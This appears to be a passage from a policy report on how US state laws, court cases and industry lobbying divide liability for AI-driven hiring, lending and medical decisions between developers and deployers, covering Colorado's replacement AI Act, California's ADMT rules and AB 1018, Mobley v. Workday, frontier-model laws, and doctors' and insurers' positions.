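The exclusion for chat tools mainly helps model providers. A laboratory whose chatbot is not meant for decisions the Act covers can keep it outside the Act by adding a sentence to its usage policy. It can avoid the EU AI Act's duty to cooperate in much the same way. If a recruiter ignores the policy and uses the chatbot to rank applicants, the exclusion may no longer apply, because it depends on whether "a person" intended the tool for such decisions. The recruiter's employer would then have a deployer's duties, but the laboratory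 would still owe it no documents and no share of the damages, since the laboratory never sold or intended the chatbot for hiring.

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce obtained the liability rule it wanted. Furman told The Sum & Substance, which the Chamber publishes, that the assignment of liability and the bar on new private lawsuits were particularly welcome. The 2024 law had not let individuals sue either, so the bar was not a new gain. The Chamber's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) does not list the bill among the 15 the Chamber opposed that session. The Chamber had fought joint liability in August and recommended the working group, and its president served on the group, so it very probably influenced the result. But technology companies wanted the same rule, and the Chamber represents developers as well as deployers.

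Legislators removed the impact assessments that the 2024 law required of deployers, and none of these clauses transferred that duty to developers.

### The lawsuit, the attorney general's rules and the January start

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement, and the law never took practical effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed it would not be enforced over the summer.

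In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the suit, which originally challenged the repealed law, could still delay the new one (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Mills reported on 8 October that the suit was continuing (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the new law's start date (*A view from DC*, 2026). Unlike California's rules, which start on the same day, Colorado's law has no minimum company size and also applies to nonprofits.

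Weiser's office has to adopt detailed rules before then. Its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page shows that it published a first draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. It circulated a revised draft on 6 October.

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would help deployers get information from further up the supply chain. A "midstream developer", which builds its product on another company's ADMT, would have to obtain that company's documents and pass them on. The draft's example is an application built on other companies' large language models. But if the laboratory that made the model does not count as a developer, it does not have to write such documents, and the midstream developer would have to collect them only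 "to the extent possible".

A developer that withholds information would have to cite its legal authority for doing so. If it relies on trade secrecy, it would still have to provide enough information to meet its duties. This would make it harder for developers to refuse deployers' questions just by claiming trade secrecy.

The October draft would also require more of deployers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a mixed association with more than three million businesses, Crenshaw (2026) objects that deployers would have to name the sources of the personal data used and that the draft is written as if they know where their vendors got it. The objection has some force, because the statute requires a deployer to give such details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary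 information. A retailer may have no practical way to find out which data broker its software vendor used.

Crenshaw asks that deployers disclose general categories or, failing that, name only their direct source. Another solution would be to require software firms to tell deployers where the data came from. This would leave applicants with more information, but it would give some of the US Chamber's members a duty that other members want to avoid.

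The US Chamber also opposes the October draft's presumption about when a system has influenced a decision. Suppose the product ranks an applicant low, and a recruiter looks at the ranking, reads the résumé and rejects the applicant. Under the draft, the ranking is presumed to have influenced the decision because the rejection is consistent with it. The retailer could rebut this, for example by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and weakens the incentive for human review. It could indeed apply when the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway. But without some presumption, a retailer could escape the Act by claiming that its recruiters always make up their own minds, and the applicant would have little evidence to the contrary.

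Businesses also want more time. The US Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office kept the January date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that, around the October hearing, technology, banking and other groups raised concerns about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws. Consumer and privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

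Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation, notice and review duties. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, estimating that it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. With so few resources, the department may rely heavily on complaints and on companies correcting violations after it notifies them.

The department must tell the legislature how many actions it has filed and completed against developers and against deployers. It must also report how many correction periods it offered to each group and how many companies missed them. The law describes the reports as annual, starting in January 2028, but the subsection requiring them expires on 1 January 2030, so only the 2028 and 2029 reports are compulsory.

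These figures will give the first official count of how enforcement of the Act falls on developers and deployers. The raw counts could mislead, because Colorado has far more companies that use hiring or lending software than companies that sell it. Ten actions against deployers could affect ten employers, while one against a developer could change a product that hundreds of employers use. The reports also do not have to cover private discrimination lawsuits, in which courts will apply the new rule on dividing fault.

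## California, New York and Illinois: separate laws for those who build and those who use

Colorado's law covers both developers and deployers and sets out how courts should divide fault between them. California, New York and Illinois mostly regulate the two groups in separate laws. Employers and banks have duties under one set of laws and the largest AI laboratories under another, so a laboratory's compliance does not relieve an employer of its own duties.

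| State | Rules mainly for those who use AI | Law for the largest model developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | Privacy agency's ADMT rules; employment regulations on automated systems | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Amendment to the state's Human Rights Act on AI in employment | SB 315, from January 2027 |

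In the hiring example, the retailer falls under the rules in the middle column, and the laboratory, if it is large enough, falls under the laws in the right column. The software firm between them has few advance duties under either set. Three successive California bills, the last of them AB 1018, would have required such firms to assess their products for bias, but all three failed.

### California's privacy rules on automated decisions

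The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains the rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) that the agency adopted in July 2025. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses ADMT for a significant decision about someone's job, loan, housing, education or health care must tell the person beforehand and explain on request how the technology reached its result. The business must also let the person opt out, unless an exception applies, including one for some hiring decisions.

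The first draft, from November 2024, was much broader. It covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, such as software that ranks candidates for a recruiter, who then chooses whom to interview. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a mixed association whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, argued that technology which only supports a decision does not make one (CalChamber, 2025). It wanted the rules to cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. It also asked the agency to delete every reference to artificial intelligence and drop its restrictions on behavioural advertising and on training ADMT.

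The agency granted most of this. The final rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter meets all three conditions, the retailer does not owe applicants the notice, opt-out or explanation. The same ranking could bring the retailer under Colorado's law, which requires only that the output materially influence the decision.

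CalChamber lost on other points. It had argued that the privacy statute created no separate right to opt out of ADMT and did not authorise advance notices, but the final rules include both the opt-out right and the notices.

The agency says it narrowed the definition in response to public comments and to match other jurisdictions. This statement is better evidence of influence than a similarity between two texts. Governor Gavin Newsom, as well as businesses, supported the narrowing and wrote to the agency to welcome it, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), which also reports that the changes to the ADMT rules reduced the rules' expected cost to businesses by 83%. IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit* reports that board members removed the term "artificial intelligence" to leave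 room for the legislature to write a comprehensive law.

The changes also reduced what software firms must tell their customers. CalChamber had complained that nothing in the privacy statute requires businesses to create documentation and share it with other companies. Under the final rules, a business that supplies ADMT for significant decisions must give its customer only the facts available to it that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. A firm that has never tested its product for bias therefore has no test results to share. Many of CalChamber's members buy such software and might have benefited from fuller documentation, but others sell it.

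TechEquity, an advocacy group, feared that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by claiming that its system did not replace human decisions (Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025)). Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns of human monitoring "in name only". The three-part test partly addresses this concern, since a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it does not count as involved. But the employer is the first to apply the test, and a rejected applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that the employer misapplied it.

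Industry groups sought further changes in a second round of comments. The Entertainment Software Association's letter welcomed "significant improvements" but asked for more changes to the rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). The agency made no more substantive changes. CalChamber (2025) then complained that thoughtful requests had "fallen on deaf ears". This was fair about the second round but overlooked how much CalChamber had obtained in the first.

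### Employment regulations that also reach some sellers

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's employment discrimination law, adopted separate regulations that took effect in October 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says they clarify how existing protections apply to automated systems. Unlike the privacy rules, they also cover systems that only assist a human decision, so a recruiter's involvement does not exempt the retailer. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did and how good the tests were.

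The regulations define an employer's "agent" to include someone who screens applicants on the employer's behalf, even if an automated system does the screening. A software firm could therefore be liable alongside its customer, but only if it does more than sell a tool.

### AB 1018 and the duties that disappeared from it

AB 1018, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would have required much more of the software firm. According to the Assembly committee, the firm would have had to evaluate its product at least once a year, including whether it was likely to affect protected groups differently. An independent auditor would have checked that the firm had done this properly, and the firm would have given the results to the retailer.

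The retailer would have had to tell applicants about the product and let them opt out, correct wrong data and appeal. If it used the product on 6,000 or more people in three years, it would also have had to hire an auditor to measure the actual results. The software firm would have received the auditor's findings for its next evaluation. This would have brought together the firm's tests and the employers' results, which are separate in the Workday case.

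The bill would also have made a deployer take over the developer's duties if it used a product on more than 6,000 people for a purpose the developer had not approved. CalMatters' *AB 1018* includes another clause, under which a deployer of that size would have taken on those duties if the developer had given it no documents. This would have given large buyers a strong reason to demand documents before signing a contract, but it would also have penalised them when a supplier failed to provide any.

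In April 2025 several insurers' associations opposed the bill outright. Associations of hospitals, doctors and bankers opposed it unless legislators amended it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records what opponents requested that July and what Bauer-Kahan agreed to change "in response to these concerns", so the link between their requests and the amendments is unusually clear. The table adds earlier requests from the Assembly committee's analysis and later changes from the bill's text.

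| Request | Made by | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt financial institutions completely | Credit unions and other financial groups | Exempt from developers' duties for financial decisions |
| Delete opt-outs, notices and appeals | CalChamber's coalition | Opt-outs deleted; a general notice beforehand became enough; appeals kept |
| Replace outside audits with self-assessment | CalChamber's coalition | Deployers' audits deleted in 2025; developers' audits delayed to 2030, then deleted |
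| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | CalChamber's coalition | Fewer local prosecutors in 2025; attorney general alone in 2026 |
| Exempt businesses with up to 100 employees | CalChamber's coalition | Exemption from corrections and appeals for those with up to 25 |
| Stop state agencies from writing their own rules | CalChamber's coalition | No; the privacy agency's rules would still have applied |

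The lenders argued that federal law already makes them explain a refusal and let customers dispute the data. They added that appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting that mortgage lenders have not regularly used for nearly thirty years. Their first point supports combining notices, which the bill later allowed. The second point is weaker, because a lender could have rejected an appeal as long as it explained why.

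CalChamber's coalition warned that mandatory audits would let a few auditors charge inflated fees, which businesses would pass on to consumers. The Assembly committee replied that the main AI governance frameworks call for outside evaluation. Bauer-Kahan still dropped the audit requirement for deployers, which removed the only planned check on how a product performed for a particular employer or hospital.

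Public bodies that use AI also objected. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), the University of California's health system expected initial costs of $42 million and continuing costs of about $24 million. Its estimate included audits, although by then the bill required them only for developers, so it may have been based partly on an earlier version of the bill or on systems the university builds itself.

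The Judicial Council of California, which governs the state's courts, had a different concern and opposed the bill unless legislators amended it (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025). Courts use software to assess whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. According to the floor analysis, the software's developers, which include universities, non-profits and the state of Virginia, might not bother to comply, and the courts could then lose the tools. This is a drawback of placing duties on developers, particularly those that earn little or nothing from the product. It matters less for commercial hiring software, whose sellers would not want to give up the Californian market.

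In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to exclude generative AI systems that are not intended or advertised for such decisions, which would have exempted most AI laboratories. Bauer-Kahan then postponed the bill to the following year for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to CalMatters (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes much of the delay to technology companies. But hospitals, insurers, banks, retailers, staffing firms and the University of California also opposed the bill, and the number of opponents does not show whose objections had the most influence.

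The bill returned on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended, in a much weaker form. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), by OCBC, a business council in Orange County, notes that the bill no longer required developers' impact assessments and audits. Developers would have had to supply mainly instructions and technical information, and nobody would have had to test the hiring product for bias. These changes went further than the recorded request of CalChamber's coalition, which had asked for self-assessment in place of audits.

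Many of the new clauses resembled Colorado's replacement law, signed three months earlier. They included similar exemptions for health providers, their business associates and medical devices, and the same 60-day correction period until 2030. The bill omitted Colorado's rule on dividing fault and its ban on indemnities for discrimination.

OCBC acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it would add another layer of state rules and expose businesses to lawsuits. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the association also opposed the bill through a coalition, and the bill died after missing the deadline to pass the Senate.

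CalChamber had told the privacy agency in February 2025 to leave such matters to elected legislators, then led the opposition when legislators took them up. A group can consistently want legislators to decide and still dislike their bill, but California has ended up without a general duty to test in either the agency's rules or statute.

### No defence that the AI acted on its own

California did pass one rule that applies along the whole supply chain. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

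Suppose a warehouse robot learns a faster route through an area where people work and injures someone. Under California's AB 316, the laboratory that built the model, the firm that adapted it and the warehouse operator cannot escape liability just by arguing that the robot chose the route itself. In England, personal injury lawyers feared that a court might accept that argument and treat learned behaviour as a new event for which no company was responsible.

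The statute doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The injured worker still has to prove a claim, and each company can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another company. The laboratory could say that the operator had switched off a safety sensor.

AB 316 also keeps California's existing rules for dividing damages. In injury cases based on comparative fault, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. If the worker's damages are $300,000 for economic losses and $200,000 for pain and suffering, and the insolvent operator is 80% at fault, a developer responsible for the other 20% owes the full $300,000 plus $40,000. If liability were purely proportional to fault, the developer would owe $100,000.

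### Mobley v. Workday: when a seller counts as an employer

In Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, the court rejected his argument that the company was an employment agency but let him argue that it had acted as the employers' agent.

Under the agency theory, Workday becomes an employer's agent when the employer delegates to its software the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Federal employment statutes include an employer's agents in their definition of "employer", so Workday would count as an employer itself. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* observes that the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision the software automated. Mobley's account of the timing supports his theory. According to Chang, rejections often arrived within minutes, frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

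If the evidence supports Workday's claim that its customers make the decisions, the theory may fail. A software firm could also reduce its risk by giving employers more control over the settings, even if few of them know how to use that control well.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over forty can choose to join. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin held that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Workday may still try to show that the applicants' situations differ too much for a collective action. The ruling bears on who is responsible, because a system that treats older people worse at hundreds of companies suggests that the cause is something the vendor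 controls.

Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, where a rule or tool disadvantages a group and no proof of intent is required. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view in other cases, HR Dive reports. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a group for older Americans, sought to support the applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). Lin ruled for the applicants in March 2026. On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), but a higher court could still overturn her ruling later.

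Private claims have become more important because the federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop relying on disparate impact, but the order does not prevent applicants from suing.

California law could extend the case further. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that Lin refused on 22 June to dismiss claims under the state's employment discrimination law. Some of the applicants live outside California, but they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools there, and Lin found this a sufficient connection. If the ruling stands, applicants in other states could use California law against the many software firms based in California.

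Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to filter out people with disabilities or illnesses. She dismissed, on procedural grounds, an attempt to add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans (ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Workday has since opposed a full class action, which the court will consider in March 2027.

If Mobley wins, applicants could sue Workday as well as the employers under the same statutes, which would give Workday a stronger reason to test its product. How the companies shared the cost would depend largely on their contracts, since the federal employment statutes have no rule like Colorado's.

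### Laws for the largest model developers

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and when they release a new model, they must report what they found. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

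SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making biological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A biased model that cost 100,000 applicants $20,000 each would not meet this definition, despite causing $2 billion in losses, because discrimination is not on the list.

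New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for these developers and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

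These laws help deployers only slightly. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it, which a hospital or bank can read before buying. But the developer does not have to test the model for the hospital's purpose, and an audit of the developer's plans for preventing catastrophes will not show whether the model misreads scans.

That may explain why associations of AI users rarely appear in the public record of the debates over these laws. Model developers, technology associations and AI safety groups did most of the arguing. CalChamber opposed SB 53, but it represents technology companies as well as users. There is little sign that associations of banks, hospitals or insurers took a position, although dozens of them fought AB 1018. They seem to have lobbied much more over duties on their own members than over duties on AI laboratories.

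### Federal proposals to override the states

Several federal proposals would pre-empt, or override, these state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order asking officials to draft a federal replacement and directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later did so in Colorado.

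In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law. They would stop states from regulating the development of AI, while preserving general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection. They would also stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This goes well beyond replacing fifty sets of rules with one, because it limits who can be held responsible. (A separate Senate bill would limit developers' liability when professionals use their products.)

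If a recruiter asked a general chatbot to exclude everyone over fifty, the rule the White House recommends would protect the chatbot's developer from state penalties. Few people would object if the developer had done nothing wrong. The rule is harder to apply when a fault in the product makes the customer's conduct unlawful, as when a retailer relies on a biased ranking. The recommendations do not settle whether "penalising" includes compensation in a private lawsuit, or whether a software firm such as Workday would count as a developer. Workday's alleged liability also rests on its own part in the screening, which may not count as a third party's conduct.

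Businesses that use AI have a reason to support a single national law. OCBC, for example, complained that a "patchwork of obligations" raises costs. But if the law shielded developers from liability, the businesses using their AI could be the only companies an injured person can sue. A retailer would then follow one set of rules but might have to pay for its supplier's mistakes as well as its own, unless its contract let it recover the money.

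## Doctors and insurers: regulated users who want duties placed on their suppliers

Doctors and insurers answer to regulators for decisions they increasingly make with software they cannot fully inspect. A state medical board can discipline a doctor who relies carelessly on a faulty diagnosis from software, and an insurance department can act against an insurer if a pricing model it bought discriminates. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, wants more of the liability to fall on the companies that develop and sell AI. Most US insurers' associations, by contrast, accept that their members are responsible, and they have opposed insurance regulators' plan to oversee suppliers directly.

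### The AMA's principle and its limits

Under AMA policy from 2019, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm, which is close to the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. MedTech Dive reported that the AMA would push for the law to hold developers accountable instead of physicians, because developers are "in the best position to manage issues of liability" when a system fails or misdiagnoses.

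The policy makes that claim only about autonomous systems, which reach a clinical conclusion without a doctor. For tools that advise a doctor, who should be responsible depends on the error. If a scan-reading tool misses small bleeds in the brain because its training data contained few of them, the developer is best placed to find and correct the problem. But if a doctor relies on the tool for a child despite a warning in the instructions that nobody has tested it on children, the doctor should be responsible, because the doctor was best placed to prevent the error.

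Under the policy, an organisation that requires doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from avoiding the harm, should also bear the liability. This matters to the many American doctors who work for hospital groups and do not choose their own software. Jesse Ehrenfeld, who led the AMA in 2023 and 2024, told TechNation that the party best suited to reduce the risk would often be the company that developed or sold the software, or the organisation that installed or bought it. That organisation is usually a hospital, so the AMA is asking for some liability to move from doctors to hospitals, which are also deployers, as well as to suppliers.

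Ehrenfeld objected to federal proposals that, in the AMA's view, would have made physicians solely liable for an algorithm's output. In 2022 the federal health department had proposed to bar health-care providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. The final rule, issued in 2024, kept this duty on providers and gave developers no matching one. It did clarify that providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

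In November 2023 the AMA's board approved further principles, under which doctors' liability for using AI should stay limited and follow existing malpractice law. In June 2026 the association's House of Delegates resolved to lobby for laws under which AI tools work "at the direction of the treating physician". This could undermine the liability policy, because the more control doctors have over a tool, the easier it is for a developer to argue that the doctors should be liable for the result. The two positions are compatible if doctors are liable for how they use a tool and developers for faults that no reasonable user would notice, but a court would still have to decide which kind of error had occurred.

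### Medical boards and the British defence bodies

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, was firmer in guidance it adopted in April 2024. Under the guidance, a doctor who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and accountable for harm that follows. The doctor should also be able to explain why they accepted or rejected the system's advice.

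This conflicts less with AMA policy than it seems. A medical board decides whether a doctor behaved professionally, not who compensates the patient, so a board could discipline a doctor for careless reliance while a court ordered the developer to pay most of the damages. Boards also have no authority over software companies, so they can direct their guidance only at doctors, whoever caused the error.

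In Britain, medical defence bodies advise doctors and pay for their legal defence and some claims, so they have a financial interest in who is liable. The research foundation of one of the largest, the Medical Protection Society, worked with the University of York and a Bradford research institute on a 2025 white paper. The paper warned that doctors might switch AI tools off if they had to bear all the liability. It said tools should give clinicians information instead of recommending a treatment, at least until reforms to product liability law made it easier to hold developers responsible.

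Researchers connected with the project had earlier described clinicians as potential "liability sinks", after the heat sinks that draw heat away from computer chips. A developer can describe its product as mere advice and leave the final decision to a doctor, who then takes the blame for both of them. The doctor may have a minute to check a result and no way to see how the system reached it. A patient's lawyer can ask why nobody questioned bad advice that the doctor accepted, or point to the warning on the screen if the doctor rejected good advice.

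Limiting AI tools to supplying information, as recommended, would not remove this problem. A tool that highlights a shadow on a scan but gives no advice on treatment still leaves a record of what the doctor missed. British hospital doctors have some protection because the NHS trust normally pays the damages, but they can still face complaints and disciplinary proceedings. So can American doctors, who often carry malpractice insurance.

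### How potential jurors and patients assign blame

*Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (Khullar et al., 2021) asked American doctors and members of the public who should be liable for an error in care that involved AI. Respondents could name more than one party.

| Who should be liable | Public | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
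| The AI vendor | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| The health-care organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Doctors were more willing than the public to blame vendors and hospitals, as their interests would suggest. But most of them still blamed the physician, a less defensive view than their association's.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. An AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave the doctor no similar protection. Doctors who choose standard treatment over an AI system's unusual recommendation may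 therefore get less credit for caution than one would expect.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) later tested a situation closer to the fear of becoming a liability sink. The researchers gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist whose patient had sued over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

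| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist got little protection when the AI system made the same mistake, and looked considerably worse when it had found the abnormality. In the brain-bleed story, when the AI had found the bleed, telling some participants how often it raised false alarms cut support for the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effect was much smaller in the cancer story.

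So doctors have a legal as well as a medical reason to want a supplier's error rates. A radiologist who can show that half of a tool's warnings are false can explain why she ignored one. Neither experiment shows how a jury would divide damages between a doctor and a developer, because participants judged only the doctor. Participants also read a short account of a case on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another.

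### Senator Lummis's bill: disclosure in return for immunity

A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would give doctors more information but make it harder for patients to sue the AI developer. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client, but it would not protect the developer if a patient consulted a chatbot alone. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield for AI developers with disclosure.

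To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers in training. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations and the ways it fails.

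In return, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors, unless it had acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. The bill defines these errors to include false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Under negligence law, companies must normally take care to prevent foreseeable harm, so the immunity would cover much of what a patient could otherwise sue a developer for. The immunity would override state law, but it would not block claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

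Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), stressed that professionals would keep their duty to verify a system's output and stand behind their advice. The bill's shield for developers would not automatically make a doctor liable for the developer's share of damages, but it could in some states. Suppose a patient in a state that uses proportional fault has $500,000 in damages, and the evidence attributes 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the doctor. If the state lets a jury assign fault to an immune party, the doctor would owe $150,000, but if it does not, the doctor could owe the full $500,000.

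| | No immunity | Immunity; jury counts the developer's share | Immunity; jury ignores the developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor pays | $150,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer pays | $350,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | $0 | $350,000 | $0 |

If the doctor had taken reasonable care and only the developer was careless, the patient might get nothing from either of them.

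The rules on updates leave another gap, because a developer that discovers a serious new fault has 30 days to revise its documents. If it learns on 1 June that its tool misses small bleeds, a patient harmed on 20 June could not use the missing update to defeat the developer's immunity, though the patient might argue that staying silent about a dangerous fault was reckless. After the deadline, the developer loses its immunity only if the failure to update causes the harm.

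The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI and advised on the drafting, tentatively supported the bill for its transparency but objected to the 30 days and the scope for redactions. It also pointed out that a company could keep its documents secret by giving up the immunity. The bill offers doctors only half of what the AMA wants. They would learn more about a tool's weaknesses, but the company best placed to correct them would have less reason to. A patient's lawyer could also argue that the doctor should have known about any published limitation.

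PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows the bill still before the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Insurance regulators hold the buyer responsible

Each US state regulates its own insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) writes common rules and guidance that states may adopt. In December 2023 it issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which explains how regulators apply existing law and creates no new statute. Under the bulletin, an insurer is responsible for decisions it supports with AI, whether it built the system or bought it. The insurer should investigate its suppliers and seek contract terms that let it audit them and require them to cooperate with regulators. British financial regulation similarly keeps banks responsible for work they outsource.

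By February 2026, 25 jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin, according to the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), which represents more than 1,300 property and casualty insurers. In its letter to the NAIC, NAMIC also describes the problem the bulletin left unsolved. When a regulator reviewing an insurer's prices asks how a model bought from a supplier works, the insurer does not know, and the supplier refuses to say because the answer is a trade secret. The regulator can punish the insurer but still won't get the information that way.

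State laws differ on who can file a supplier's model with the regulator. In Virginia, the insurer must obtain the details and file the whole model itself, unless the supplier becomes a licensed rate service organisation and files directly. In some other states, unlicensed suppliers can already file their models.

### The 2025 proposal to register suppliers

The NAIC's draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (December 2025) would have gone much further. Suppliers of models or data would have had to register before insurers could use their products in pricing, underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms), claims, marketing, fraud detection or reviews of medical treatment. They would also have had to document how they develop and test their models, give regulators access on request, and certify every year that their controls worked.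 Regulators could have rejected individual models. Insurers would have kept all their existing responsibilities.

According to the NAIC (2026), 23 interested parties sent comments on the draft rule. Most insurers opposed it, even though it would force their suppliers to answer questions. The American Council of Life Insurers, in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026), argued that compulsory registration was unnecessary because insurers were already ultimately responsible, and proposed a voluntary scheme instead. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association reported that few recent proposals had caused its members such consistent concern, and one member worried that the draft could cover even a free internet search.

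Their main fear was that general technology companies might stop selling to insurers rather than register, and that insurers could lose models they had built their operations around. The National Alliance of Life Companies, which represents smaller insurers, argued that its members depend on start-ups because they cannot afford to build such tools themselves. If the start-ups left, only large insurers would be able to keep up.

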